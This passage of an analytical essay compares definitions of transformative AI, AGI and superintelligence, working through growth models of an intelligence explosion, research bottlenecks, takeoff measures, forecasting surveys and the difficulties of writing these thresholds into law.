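MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI's contribution to research by how many human researchers would be needed to match it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the web version of their paper, estimates that running a model of given ability becomes about ten times more efficient each year, while the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. Together these trends would increase AI research effort 25-fold a year. That is growth of 2,400 percent, about 600 times the growth rate of human research effort, which is about 4 percent a year.

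They then ask what would happen in the ten years after AI research effort catches up with human research effort. In the conservative case, companies can no longer make their training runs larger. In the aggressive case they can, and AI also improves its own software, with each improvement leading to further ones. The web version puts the chance of such a feedback loop at roughly even.

| Yearly growth after AI catches up | Conservative | Aggressive |
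|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | None | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running AI | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| Total growth in effort over ten years | About 10 million-fold | About 100 trillion-fold |

A millionfold increase in research would not speed up invention a millionfold, because research has diminishing returns. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and every field gets harder once people have made the easy discoveries. MacAskill and Moorhouse represent both effects with a standard formula from growth economics:

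$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, measured by total factor productivity, and the left-hand side is its growth rate. $S$ is research effort, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The values $\lambda = 0.75$, for duplication, and $\beta = 2.4$, for the growing difficulty of discovery, come from earlier studies. At this $\lambda$, a hundred times as much research effort makes progress only about 32 times faster.

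For technology to grow at a steady rate, effort must grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty, so that $\lambda$ times the growth of effort equals $\beta$ times the growth of technology. When effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by $0.75 \times 4 / 2.4$, or 1.25 percent. A century in a decade requires ten times that rate, 12.5 percent. To reach it at once, effort must jump by a factor of $10^{1/0.75}$, or about 21.5. To stay there, effort must then grow by 40 percent a year. The total increase over ten years is

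$$21.5 \times 1.4^{10} \approx 620$$

The figure in the conservative case is ten million. According to the formula, this would improve technology about 50-fold, an improvement that would take more than 300 years at the normal pace.

A century of technological progress in a decade is close to the lower end of Cotra's threshold. If total factor productivity grew by 12.5 percent a year, with hours worked and capital's share of income as in the earlier example, output would grow by about 20 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that faster invention may raise measured productivity by less than this, because of the shift in spending Baumol described. A tenfold speed-up is still far smaller than the several orders of magnitude that Bostrom and colleagues imagined.

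None of this requires a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The calculation counts researchers, so it would also hold for enough machines of ordinary human ability, although MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to go well beyond that. They are less certain about when AI will catch up with people. In one version of the paper they consider it fairly likely that AI will match the best human researchers "within the coming years", but they allow a decade or two in the web version.

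### Experiments, materials and institutions

The main objection applies the bottleneck argument to research, which needs equipment and experiments as well as thinking. For example, a trial that follows patients for five years would take that long even if a superintelligence designed it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would slow progress, and they estimate by how much. They split research effort into thinking, $C$, and physical work and equipment, $P$, and combine the two as $S = C^{0.7}P^{0.3}$. If $P$ doesn't grow at all, a 620-fold rise in $S$ requires thinking to rise by a factor of $620^{1/0.7}$, or about 9,800. They round the requirement to 10,000, which their conservative case still exceeds a thousandfold. (They give the conservative increase as ten million-fold in one place and ten billion-fold in another, but the smaller figure is enough.)

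This result depends heavily on the formula, which assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing equipment. Suppose instead that research needs both in a fixed balance, as in the two-task economy, so that $S = 1/(0.7/C + 0.3/P)$. With $P$ fixed at 1, even infinite thinking can raise $S$ only to 3.3. Invention would then speed up at most about two and a half times, too little to fit a century of progress into a decade. The disagreement is therefore more about how far thinking can replace laboratory work than about how clever the machines would be.

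They concede something similar in a footnote about experiments that must run one after another. The footnote uses a model, suggested by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the rate of technological growth depends on the logarithm of research effort. If discoveries don't get harder, ten million times the effort raises growth from 1.5 percent to 19.6 percent a year. This is still about 13 times the normal rate, but reaching ten times the normal rate takes roughly 160,000 times the effort, far more than 620. Since discoveries do get harder, they admit that their case "no longer seems clear" under this model.

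One reply to the general objection is that average progress doesn't depend on the slowest field. Mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance enormously while particle physics stood still, and this may be enough for a century's worth of progress in total. The reply is a weaker defence of Bostrom and colleagues' definition, which requires advances across a very wide range of sectors, so a world with astonishing mathematics but ordinary medicine would not meet it.

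A better reply is that plentiful thinking would make experiments more productive. If laboratory time were the scarce resource, it would make sense to devote the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to designing the best possible experiment and analysing its results. AI could also reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and direct people to run others in parallel. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that machines could master many fields at once and apply ideas from one to another. All this could reduce the number of experiments a discovery needs, but it would not shorten an experiment designed to show what happens after five years.

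Equipment need not stay scarce either. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an "industrial explosion" once robots can build factories that make more robots. In their example, automated factories could double in number every two years if they only built more factories. If three quarters of them did so, the stock would grow by 75 percent every two years, or about 32 percent a year, just above Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. A robot that cost $100,000, did the work of five people on $50,000 salaries and had running costs of $25,000 a year would pay for itself in under six months. Investors would then have a strong reason to buy more robots, but the example assumes that robots can already do the job, which was far from true when MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote.

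Raw materials might eventually limit growth. By one estimate, using solar panels to produce a hundred times as much energy as humanity uses now would take about 20 billion tons of copper, but known and estimated deposits total only about 6.6 billion tons. One proposed solution is to extract copper from poorer rock through better mining and use less of it through better engineering. This seems reasonable over the long run, and copper would not run out until the economy had grown many times over. Limited materials are therefore a stronger objection to endless growth than to a decade of very fast growth.

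Institutions are a harder problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that American regulators held a key meeting on a Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they had to give 15 days' public notice. They worry mainly that slow governments would make momentous decisions too late. But slow approval also delays the advances, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that only a few countries would need to remove the barriers, because those countries would grow so much faster that others would feel pressure to follow. This argument is more convincing for factories and weapons than for medicines or courts, where patients and defendants depend on their own country's rules.

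The argument makes a large speed-up plausible in fields where most of the work is thinking and computing. It is less convincing as a case for a fast revolution in every sector, which the effects condition requires.

### Superintelligence in politics

Political texts have mostly defined superintelligence by ability. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It lists possible effects, including mass economic redundancy and human extinction, as reasons for the ban rather than as part of the description, so a machine with the required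 abilities would be banned even if it never changed the economy.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an American bill from the previous month, defines artificial superintelligence by both its ability and its potential for harm. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the bill, which would have the government test advanced AI systems before their release. To meet the definition, an AI must be able to work independently for long periods and match or exceed people in most domains. It must also have the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control and endanger humanity. The bill sets a lower standard of ability than Bostrom does, since matching people is enough. The effect it refers to is also very different from the advances that Bostrom and colleagues describe. A machine that revolutionised every industry and stayed safely under control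 would meet their definition but not the senators'.

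## What the definitions share, and how their thresholds differ

We have to compare the definitions by what they require, not by their names. Definitions of "superintelligence" differ in their requirements, while Karnofsky's "transformative AI" and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's "radically transformative AI" have similar ones.

### Features the definitions seem to share

All the definitions leave the AI's design open, though it is easy to overstate how open. Three other features are common but not universal: counting AI's combined effect on society instead of one system's, requiring change in many sectors, and comparing AI with earlier technologies.

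No definition in the family specifies how the AI must be built. Cotra's comes closest because it requires "software", which would exclude a human brain with extra circuitry. But several definitions set conditions on what the AI can do. AGI in OpenAI's Charter must be "highly autonomous", and machine superintelligence must greatly exceed human cognitive abilities as well as have large effects. Horowitz's 2018 definition of transformative AI is the extreme case because it mentions no effect on society, although Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI lists it in the impact family. It covers AI that can go beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, so it would exclude a superintelligence even if that system caused a second Industrial Revolution.

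The definitions concern the total effect on society, however many systems produce it. This suits general-purpose technologies and military transformations, which exist only through many uses combined. But Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone accept "any AI technology or application", so a single program or a single superintelligent machine could also qualify.

Some of the definitions don't require broad effects. Karnofsky deliberately allowed for AI whose impact comes from a few domains, and narrowly transformative AI changes mainly one. Cotra's definition doesn't mention sectors, but the growth it requires almost has to be broad. If AI sped up only one industry, making up a tenth of the world economy, while everything else kept growing at 3 percent, that industry would have to grow by 273 percent in the first year for total output to grow by 30 percent.

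About half of the definitions need no historical comparison. OpenAI's Charter compares machines with human workers. Bostrom and colleagues compare them with human minds, and the speed of the advances with the pace of present-day civilisation. Beckstead compares the effects of AI with a world that has never existed.

| Definition | Object named | Kind of change | Size required | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
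| General-purpose technology | A technology | Spread through production; inventions by adopters | Wide use, no number | Electricity, steam, computers |
| Strategic general-purpose technology | A technology | Economic value and national security | "Vast" value, "substantial" effect | None |
| General-purpose military transformation | A historical process | Military effectiveness | A broad range of military uses | Electrification |
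| Karnofsky's transformative AI, Definition 1 | AI | Any transition in civilisation | Comparable or greater | Agricultural or industrial revolution |
| Karnofsky's transformative AI, Definition 2 | AI systems or an AI-centred technology | Research, jobs, or another cause of a transition | All functions of scientists, most jobs or wages, or the main driver | Work in 2016; the same two revolutions |
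| Dafoe's transformative AI | Advanced AI | Welfare, wealth or power | "Radical" | None |
| Cotra's transformative AI | Software | Growth of world output | Tenfold | Present growth |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues' transformative AI | AI | Growth of total factor productivity | At least three to five times | Historical average |
| Narrowly transformative AI | An AI technology or application | Irreversible change in one domain | No number | Nuclear weapons |
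| Transformative AI, middle level | An AI technology or application | Irreversible change in most important aspects of life | No number | Electricity, combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | An AI technology or application | The same, plus measures of human progress | "Radical" | Agricultural and industrial revolutions |
| AGI in OpenAI's Charter | Autonomous systems | Who or what is better at paid work | "Most" valuable work | Human workers |
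| Beckstead's AGI | AI systems | Any profound transformation | As large as cheap AI replacing all labour | An imagined world |
| Machine superintelligence | General AI | Pace of technological and economic advance | Revolutionary, in many sectors | Human minds; today's pace of change |

### Production, growth, invention, welfare and power

The third column mixes the level of output, its growth rate and the pace of invention, which can change separately. If AI raised output by half over ten years and then stopped improving, output would stay higher for good but growth would return to normal. Invention comes before production, so a laboratory could create a thousand excellent designs a year without raising output if nobody had the materials to build them.

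Welfare covers health, freedom and happiness as well as income, so it can fall while production rises. State power is partly relative, because rival armies that benefit equally from AI gain no advantage over each other.

Any of these changes can be irreversible, whatever its size. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a change practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available at the time. Karnofsky's definitions have no such test, although he chose the two revolutions as his yardstick because he believed they had changed civilisation permanently.

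### Which definitions imply which

If AI does everything it could do, possible and actual change are the same, and some of the definitions imply others by their wording alone. Every strategic general-purpose technology is a general-purpose technology, and every general-purpose military transformation results from a general-purpose technology. All radically transformative AI meets the criteria for the middle level, because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone included those criteria in their definition of radically transformative AI.

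None of these implications holds in reverse. Transport infrastructure has many uses, but Leung excludes it from the strategic group because its builders can't capture enough of its value. A general-purpose technology that transformed every army within five years would do so too quickly to meet Ding and Dafoe's definition. Electricity reaches the middle level but not the radical one.

Electricity is also the standard example of a general-purpose technology, but that category is not the same as the middle level. Bekar and his co-authors count the laser as general-purpose, although most important aspects of life would be much the same without it. Conversely, an AI system that monitored every conversation could change work, friendship and politics even if it had only one use and led to no further inventions.

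Neither Cotra's definition nor Karnofsky's Definition 1 implies the other. Cotra's looks stricter, but it sets no minimum duration for the growth. If the economy grew by 30 percent a year for three years and then went back to 3 percent, output would be about twice what it would otherwise have been, which is far from another Industrial Revolution. Growth at that rate for a generation would meet both definitions. Definition 1 also covers transitions as slow as the spread of farming, which Cotra's definition excludes.

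Definition 1 also does not imply that AI is a general-purpose technology. Suppose a single AI system designed a cheap fusion reactor and its owners then switched the AI system off. If the reactor changed the world, AI would have precipitated a transition without spreading beyond one laboratory.

OpenAI's definition of AGI and Karnofsky's jobs condition overlap, but a system could meet either one without meeting the other. Software that outperformed people at most work but cost ten times as much would be AGI and would fail the jobs condition. If software instead did the jobs of 2016 only as well and as cheaply as people, it would meet the jobs condition but would not be AGI, because OpenAI's definition requires it to outperform people.

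Machine superintelligence comes close to implying radically transformative AI. Revolutionary advances across most sectors would surely affect income and health, so the implication fails only if people could reverse those advances. But superintelligence doesn't imply AGI in OpenAI's sense. A brilliant machine that only answered questions wouldn't be "highly autonomous", even if people used its answers to remake every industry. Conversely, a tireless machine slightly better than the average employee could be AGI without being superintelligent.

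The definitions therefore can't be ranked from weakest to strongest on a single scale, and a forecast made under one often can't be converted into a forecast under another.

### Three invented futures

The following scenarios are inventions, and each isolates a different kind of change.

- **Slow spread.** Over forty years AI reaches most industries and prompts many new products. World growth rises from 3 to 4 percent a year. People still do most jobs, with AI as a tool.
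- **Permanent surveillance.** AI reads messages, payments and camera footage so well that many authoritarian governments can stop any opposition before it forms. Their rule becomes permanent. World growth stays at 3 percent.
- **Automated research.** AI does nine tenths of all research and people do the rest. Clinical trials, mining and construction can't keep up with the inventions, so world growth rises only to 6 percent. Outside research, people still do most jobs.

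| Definition | Slow spread | Permanent surveillance | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technology | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strategic general-purpose technology | If it affects security | No | If it affects security |
| General-purpose military transformation | If armies adopt it widely | No | If armies adopt it widely and gradually |
| Karnofsky's Definition 1 | Probably not | Disputed | If the growth lasts |
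| Karnofsky's Definition 2 | No | Disputed | No |
| Dafoe's transformative AI | Disputed | Yes | If the growth lasts |
| Cotra's transformative AI | No | No | No |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues' transformative AI | No | No | Just |
| Narrowly transformative AI | No, too broad | Yes | No, too broad |
| Transformative AI, middle level | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Radically transformative AI | No | Disputed | If the growth lasts |
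| AGI in OpenAI's Charter | No | No | No |
| Beckstead's AGI | Probably not | Disputed | Disputed |
| Machine superintelligence | No | No | No |

In the slow-spread scenario, output after forty years is about 47 percent higher than it would have been without AI. This is easily enough for a general-purpose technology and for the middle level, for which a pervasive rise in productivity is a key sign. Whether it meets Karnofsky's Definition 1 depends on how we interpret the word "comparable". Cotra put world growth at about 0.1 percent a year before 1700 and about 1 percent after 1850. In percentage points, AI would add slightly more to growth in this scenario than the Industrial Revolution did. As a ratio, the Industrial Revolution multiplied growth by ten, while AI would multiply it by one and a third. Cotra used the ratio, which seems right for judging how abruptly life changes, but Definition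 1 doesn't require it.

The definitions differ most on the surveillance scenario. It fails every test based on output. It also fails Ding and Dafoe's test, because a government that can crush opposition at home doesn't necessarily have a better army. It meets Dafoe's definition because he lists "power" as an alternative to welfare and wealth. It may also meet Beckstead's, since the transformation can be large "in economic terms or otherwise". Karnofsky left such cases open.

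Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give AI surveillance as an example of the narrow level on the three-level scale, but they accept that it might have much wider effects if it led to robust authoritarianism. If those effects reached most important aspects of life, the scenario might go straight to the radical level. That level also covers the reversal of social trends that people had thought practically irreversible, and the spread of democracy could be one of them. Muehlhauser's six long-run measures include the share of people living in a democracy, but the examples of measures that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give don't include political freedom. The scenario's level could therefore depend on whose measures we use.

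Even the word "irreversible" is ambiguous here. The rulers are a group with the knowledge and resources to switch off the cameras, so under a strict reading of the test the change is reversible, even if they have no wish to reverse it. A more sensible reading would count the change as irreversible if the people who want it undone can't undo it, but the definition doesn't make that distinction.

The growth thresholds differ most on the automated-research scenario. In 2020 Cotra noted that most economists thought even 6 percent growth implausible this century, yet that is less than a third of what her definition requires. By the earlier growth formula, 6 percent growth corresponds to a tripling of productivity growth if hours worked and capital's share of income stay the same. That just meets the lower end of the "at least three to five times" threshold that Wladawsky-Berger reports, but falls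 short of the upper end.

The AI in this case does only most of the research, so it does not meet Karnofsky's Definition 2, which requires AI that could fulfil *all* the necessary functions of human scientists. Whether the case meets Definition 1 depends more on how long the growth lasts. After ten years of 6 percent growth, output is 1.8 times its starting level, which is too small a change to compare with the Industrial Revolution. After forty years, output is about ten times its starting level, and the comparison is reasonable.

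The machines in this scenario might be far more intelligent than any scientist and still not qualify as machine superintelligence. The definition requires revolutionary advances in both technology and the economy, and an economy that doubles every 12 years instead of every 23 is growing only about twice as fast as ours. The economic requirement can exclude a machine whose best designs have not yet been manufactured, which may seem too strict, but without it the definition would cover only what the machine can think of.

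### Does the comparison with history help?

Karnofsky used history to answer people who dismiss a transition caused by AI as unprecedented. Two such transitions have happened in the last 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300 or so. They show that civilisation can change this much, though two events are too few to give a reliable frequency. Cotra also used history to justify her choice of a factor of ten, which would otherwise have been arbitrary.

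The comparison is much less useful for predicting how AI will change society, because the forecast depends on which part of history one chooses. In a paper on productivity, researchers at RAND suggest that AI may follow earlier transformational technologies, whose economic effects took time to develop. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) starts from the longer period in which world growth kept speeding up, and examines whether AI could restart that acceleration. Both readings are reasonable. To choose between them, we need to know whether AI can replace human labour broadly, and we can't learn that by studying steam or electricity.

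The historical record also offers less to compare AI with than the definitions suggest. Muehlhauser left the agricultural revolution off his chart because most of it took place before recorded history, so one of Karnofsky's two yardsticks has hardly any measurements behind it. The other, the Industrial Revolution, is better documented, but it may be a reason not to extrapolate from the past. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote Mokyr's description of it as a phase transition in which "the old parameters no longer hold". If AI caused a similar break, relationships estimated from earlier data might fail when people needed them.

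An analogy also influences what people pay attention to. Maas cites research by Murdick and others showing that the definition of "AI research" affects which country appears to be ahead. Historical comparisons could have a similar effect. An official who compares AI to electricity will probably look at factories and training, while one who compares it to nuclear weapons will look at treaties and arsenals.

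Historical comparisons still help to estimate roughly how large AI's effects could be, but it can be misleading to assume the same timetable or causes. For example, AI could match electricity's effect on income in less than forty years.

### Can a definition ignore good and bad?

Most of the definitions try to be neutral about whether the change is welcome. *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?* gives a good reason for this when it describes many of AI's effects as uncertain "even as to sign", including whether AI will spread power or concentrate it, and whether it will expand or restrict individual liberty. If a change had to be good to count as transformative, nobody could warn about dangerous transformative AI without contradicting themselves. People whose political views led them to disagree about whether a change was good also couldn't agree that it was transformative.

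A definition can favour positive change even if it avoids words like "good". Growth thresholds count only increases, so no economic collapse can meet them, however large. "Revolutionary advances" also sounds like progress. Dafoe's "radical changes" covers improvement and ruin equally, which makes his definition more neutral but harder to measure.

The choice of measure also determines whose losses count. Brynjolfsson and colleagues include decision-making power and human well-being among their nine research topics, but their threshold for transformative AI uses only productivity. In a paper that Agrawal and colleagues summarise, Athey and Morton describe a "double harm" to countries that import AI from powerful foreign suppliers, in which workers lose jobs and high AI prices reduce what people can buy. They find that AI can lower welfare in these countries even when it raises productivity.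 The world economy could therefore meet a growth threshold while many countries became worse off.

Requiring irreversibility leaves out harms that can be reversed. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone exclude racial and gender bias in AI systems from their scale because they consider it reversible to a significant degree, given how much progress people have made against such bias in the past century. This is consistent with their definition, but it means that an AI could cause an injustice that millions of people suffer for decades and still not count as even narrowly transformative.

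## When a definition counts as met

A forecast or law that uses one of these definitions depends on when AI meets it. Two definitions can require a change of the same size and still be met years apart. A definition may count as met when a system exists that could cause the change, when people can no longer stop the change, or when the change has happened.

Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* uses European colonial expansion to show that a "point of no return" can come long before economic growth speeds up. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. He thinks the rest of the world had passed its point of no return by then, although world growth didn't pick up strongly until around 1850.

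The moments can also come in a different order. If rival governments were racing to build the system and none would stop, the change might become unstoppable before anyone had built it. The point of no return is also hard to date, because it depends on who wants to stop the change and how much they would sacrifice to do so.

### "Precipitates", "causes" and "capable of"

A definition's verb usually shows which moment it refers to. Karnofsky's Definition 1 uses "precipitates", meaning "brings about", so on a strict reading there must be a transition. But he didn't say how much of it must have taken place. Muehlhauser favours an early date in a footnote to his 2019 note on the term "transformative AI". He explains that Open Philanthropy didn't necessarily expect AI to have had an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution within the period it was considering, and saw only a decent chance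 that such an impact would be more or less "locked in" by then. On this reading, AI could meet Definition 1 before economic statistics showed any change.

The conditions in Definition 2 count as met at different points. The jobs condition requires only that systems be "capable of" doing the work. The science condition begins with the same words, but it also requires that people "ultimately" credit the technology AI develops as the main driver of a transition. Nobody could confirm this until historians had agreed on the cause, and they still disagree about the role of steam in the Industrial Revolution.

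Cotra's definition is a potential-effect definition, although its word "causes" sounds like a realised effect. It assumes that people use the software wherever that is profitable. On AXRP, she described a model that would make the economy double within a couple of years if "you dropped it into the world today".

The word "today" matters if progress is gradual. Suppose five models arrive one after another, and each makes the economy grow 1.6 times faster than before. Together they speed up growth about tenfold ($1.6^5 \approx 10.5$), but none comes close to a tenfold effect on the economy it enters. The fifth might have had that effect if it had appeared first, so whether it meets the definition depends on which year's economy we imagine introducing it into.

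Davidson's later report for Open Philanthropy, on how quickly AI might progress, defines potential more strictly. It refers to AI that could "readily" perform a task, meaning that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes to their software and working routines. A machine that could do an accountant's work only after a reorganisation too expensive to be profitable would not qualify.

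### A superhuman machine in a sealed building

An extreme case shows the difference between potential and realised effects. Suppose that in 2030 a laboratory builds a machine that is far better than any human at every kind of mental work and cheap to run. The government seals it in a building with no network connection. A few inspectors may test it, but nobody may use its ideas. In 2040 the government destroys it.

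| Definition | Key words | Met between 2030 and 2040? |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technology | "having an unusually broad and deep impact" | No |
| Strategic general-purpose technology | "has the potential to deliver" | Yes, if it has many uses |
| General-purpose military transformation | "influence military effectiveness" | No |
| Karnofsky's Definition 1 | "precipitates" | No |
| Karnofsky's Definition 2, jobs condition | "capable of performing" | Yes, if office work earned over half of world wages in 2016 |
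| Karnofsky's 2021 wording | "powerful enough to bring us" | Yes |
| Cotra's transformative AI | "causes", assuming profitable use | Yes, if bottlenecks wouldn't prevent the growth |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level | "potential to lead to" | Yes |
| AGI in OpenAI's Charter | "outperform" | Yes, if mental work is most of the total |
| Beckstead's AGI | "power" a transformation | No |
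| Machine superintelligence | "capable of bringing about" | Yes, if its ideas could have worked quickly |

In this scenario, nobody outside the building noticed any difference. A prediction of transformative AI by 2035 would be right by Cotra's definition but wrong by Karnofsky's Definition 1. It would still be wrong on the "locked in" reading of Definition 1, because the government could destroy the machine and eventually did.

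The "yes" answers are also harder to verify than they look. The inspectors could measure how well the machine wrote software or designed drugs, but they would have to predict its effect on the world economy. An economist who expected physical experiments and regulation to hold growth to 6 percent would say that the machine failed Cotra's test, while a colleague who expected 30 percent growth would conclude from the same results that it passed. A definition based on potential effects can give an earlier date, but nobody can observe those effects until somebody uses the machine.

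Cotra accepted on AXRP that her definition was not concrete, and said that her team had more specific systems in mind when planning. One was a "virtual human" that could do a remote worker's job about as well, as cheaply and as quickly as a person. She thought such a system would be sufficient for transformative AI but not strictly necessary, since a system with some superhuman abilities and some gaps might have the same effect. An inspector could test whether a system was a virtual human, but would still have to rely on economic theory to judge whether it would speed up growth tenfold.

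### Christiano's measure of gradual change

A growth threshold sets how fast the economy must grow, but not how it reaches that rate. An economy could reach growth of 100 percent a year after several years at 20 to 50 percent, or jump there from 3 percent. Christiano's condition for a gradual change, which he called a "slow takeoff", distinguishes these cases. As quoted by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, it requires "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year doubling. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

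The word "complete" means that the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. If the intervals could overlap, almost any growth explosion would count as gradual, because a year in which output doubles is also part of a four-year period in which output at least doubles, provided it didn't shrink in the other three years.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used "slow takeoff" for a change that takes decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years and "fast" for minutes to days. A change that Christiano calls slow could easily be moderate by Bostrom's standard.

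A four-year doubling means average growth of 19 percent a year, just below the lower end of Cotra's threshold. The measure therefore depends roughly on whether the world would spend a few years near her threshold before growth became much faster. This adds a claim about warning time, which matters to a government that needs several years to pass a law.

The warning can be weaker than the word "gradual" suggests. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers an economy in which AI can fully replace people, so that total output is simply what people produce plus what AI produces. AI's output triples every year. If people's output also grows by 3 percent a year, the economy develops as follows:

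| Year | AI's output compared with people's | Growth of total output over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | |
| 1 | 4% | 6% |
| 2 | 12% | 11% |
| 3 | 34% | 24% |
| 4 | 100% | 53% |
| 5 | 291% | 102% |

Total output rises 2.2-fold in the first four years and doubles in the fifth, so the change counts as gradual. But annual growth rises from 11 percent to 102 percent in only three years, and more than half of the increase in output over the first four years comes in the fourth year.

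If AI's output quadrupled every year instead, total output would start doubling annually once AI produced about half as much as people. Total output would have risen by only about 67 percent in the four years before that, so the change would fail Christiano's test. The dividing line is close to a tripling of AI's output each year, and people might not notice much difference between living through a tripling and living through a quadrupling.

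They might also be slow to recognise either. The discussion under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* includes a scenario in which American output doubles in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then doubles again in seven. A cautious observer might not accept that a new kind of growth had begun until the end of the second doubling.

The measure also works only if the economy survives. Some people who expect a sudden AI takeover think growth could stay at around 5 percent until a machine killed everybody. There would then be no four-year or one-year doubling, so the measure could not show how abrupt the change had been.

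### One set of beliefs, several dates

Forecasts of advanced AI often differ because forecasters are answering different questions. Suppose a forecaster is certain of this sequence. A machine outperforms people at most valuable work in 2032. By 2034, a better version could speed up growth tenfold if firms used it wherever that was profitable. Nobody can stop the change after 2037, and growth reaches ten times its old rate in 2045. She would give 2032 for AGI, but she could honestly give 2034, 2037 or 2045 for transformative AI, depending on the definition.

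Uncertainty can push the dates much further apart. Suppose she instead thinks there is a 55 percent chance that the capable machine will exist by 2050 and, if it does, an 80 percent chance that very fast growth will also have begun by then. The chance of both is 0.55 × 0.8, or 44 percent. Her median date is therefore before 2050 for the machine but after 2050 for the growth, which might have no median date if she thinks it may never come. Adding a condition that she expects to hold has moved the median by an unknown number of decades.

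Delayed adoption doesn't explain every such gap. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median dates were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour meant that for any occupation, people could build machines to do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption by employers.

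Both questions are therefore about what machines could do. An occupation consists of tasks, so full automation of occupations shouldn't come later than machines that could do every task. The 69-year gap must come from how people respond to the wording. A question about occupations may make them picture a particular nurse or plumber, with all the awkward parts of the job, while "every task" sounds like a list of tests. The gap was only ten years at the early end of the forecasts, where researchers gave a 10 percent chance that machines could do every task by 2027 and every occupation by 2037.

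A term can also change its meaning from one survey to the next. Karnofsky's 2016 essay relied on a 2014 survey that defined high-level machine intelligence as a system able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave this a 10 percent chance by 2024. The words "most" and "typical" make this definition far easier to meet than the 2023 version. Comparing the two surveys to see whether researchers had become more optimistic would therefore confuse a change of definition with a change of opinion. Karnofsky also suspected that many respondents answered off the cuff, with little attempt to break the problem into parts.

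Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has two long-running questions about general AI that avoid such vague words. For "weakly general" AI, a single system must pass a conversation test, solve language puzzles that need common sense, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari video game. For the other question, the system must pass a harder conversation test and also show programming skill and expert knowledge, and assemble a complicated model car. In 2025, forecasters on the site expected the second system several years after the first. The need for robotic hands plausibly explains part of that gap. These questions are much easier to settle than Karnofsky's, but a machine could pass every test without changing anyone's job.

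By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 question about Silver's scale covers only how much AI will have affected humanity by 2040, so the sealed machine would count for nothing. Readers can't tell whether a 2026 Metaculus forecast of "general AI" agrees with a 2026 Institute forecast of a "technology of the century" without an assumption about how soon abilities lead to effects.

### A rule that starts too late

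Suppose a law required developers to obtain a licence before releasing any AI that made the world economy grow ten times faster. Nobody could tell which systems needed a licence until it was too late to require one. Statisticians would publish the growth figures after the year ended, and then argue about how much of the growth AI had caused.

Maas, in a review for the Institute for Law & AI, describes this as a drawback of impact-based definitions generally. Drawing partly on the legal scholar Jonas Schuett, Maas lists several requirements for a good legal definition: it should cover neither too much nor too little, and be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Some writers add "ex ante clarity", meaning that one can tell whether a model falls under the rule before its release, or ideally before anyone builds it. A definition based on realised effects cannot provide this clarity,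 because it is met only once the effects have occurred. One based on potential effects could in principle apply before release, but the regulator would have to persuade a court on a question of growth theory.

The benefits that Maas sees in impact-based definitions, such as easier comparison with earlier technologies, help researchers more than regulators. He also notes that the terms are obscure outside academic debate. This is a bigger problem in court, because courts in many countries interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning. A judge unfamiliar with Karnofsky's work might reasonably decide that "transformative AI" included a popular chatbot, since newspapers often call such products transformative. Lawmakers can prevent this by defining the term in the statute, but they then have to choose words that a court can apply.

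Regulators therefore usually choose something they can check in advance and hope that it tracks what they care about. When it doesn't, Maas calls the problem "governance misspecification". The American limit on computer exports and the ban on nuclear weapons "in orbit" are examples. The export limit may have harmed national security by holding back American manufacturers. Early American rules on drones and self-driving cars also covered too much or too little, and lawmakers repealed some of them.

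When a technology is new, nobody knows its effects well enough to regulate them, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology may be too entrenched to change easily. This is called the Collingridge dilemma. If a rule applies only after the effects have occurred, regulators can act on better information, but they may be too late to change the technology easily.

### The Windfall Clause

For some rules, it doesn't matter that a threshold is visible only after it has been crossed. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a promise by an AI company to give away a large share of its profits if they ever become so high that the company could hardly have earned them without an economically transformative breakthrough in AI.

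Suppose the world produces $100 trillion a year, and a company has promised to donate half of any profit above a threshold of 1 percent of that, or $1 trillion. If its profit is $3 trillion, it owes half of the $2 trillion above the threshold, which is $1 trillion. If its profit is $900 billion, it owes nothing.

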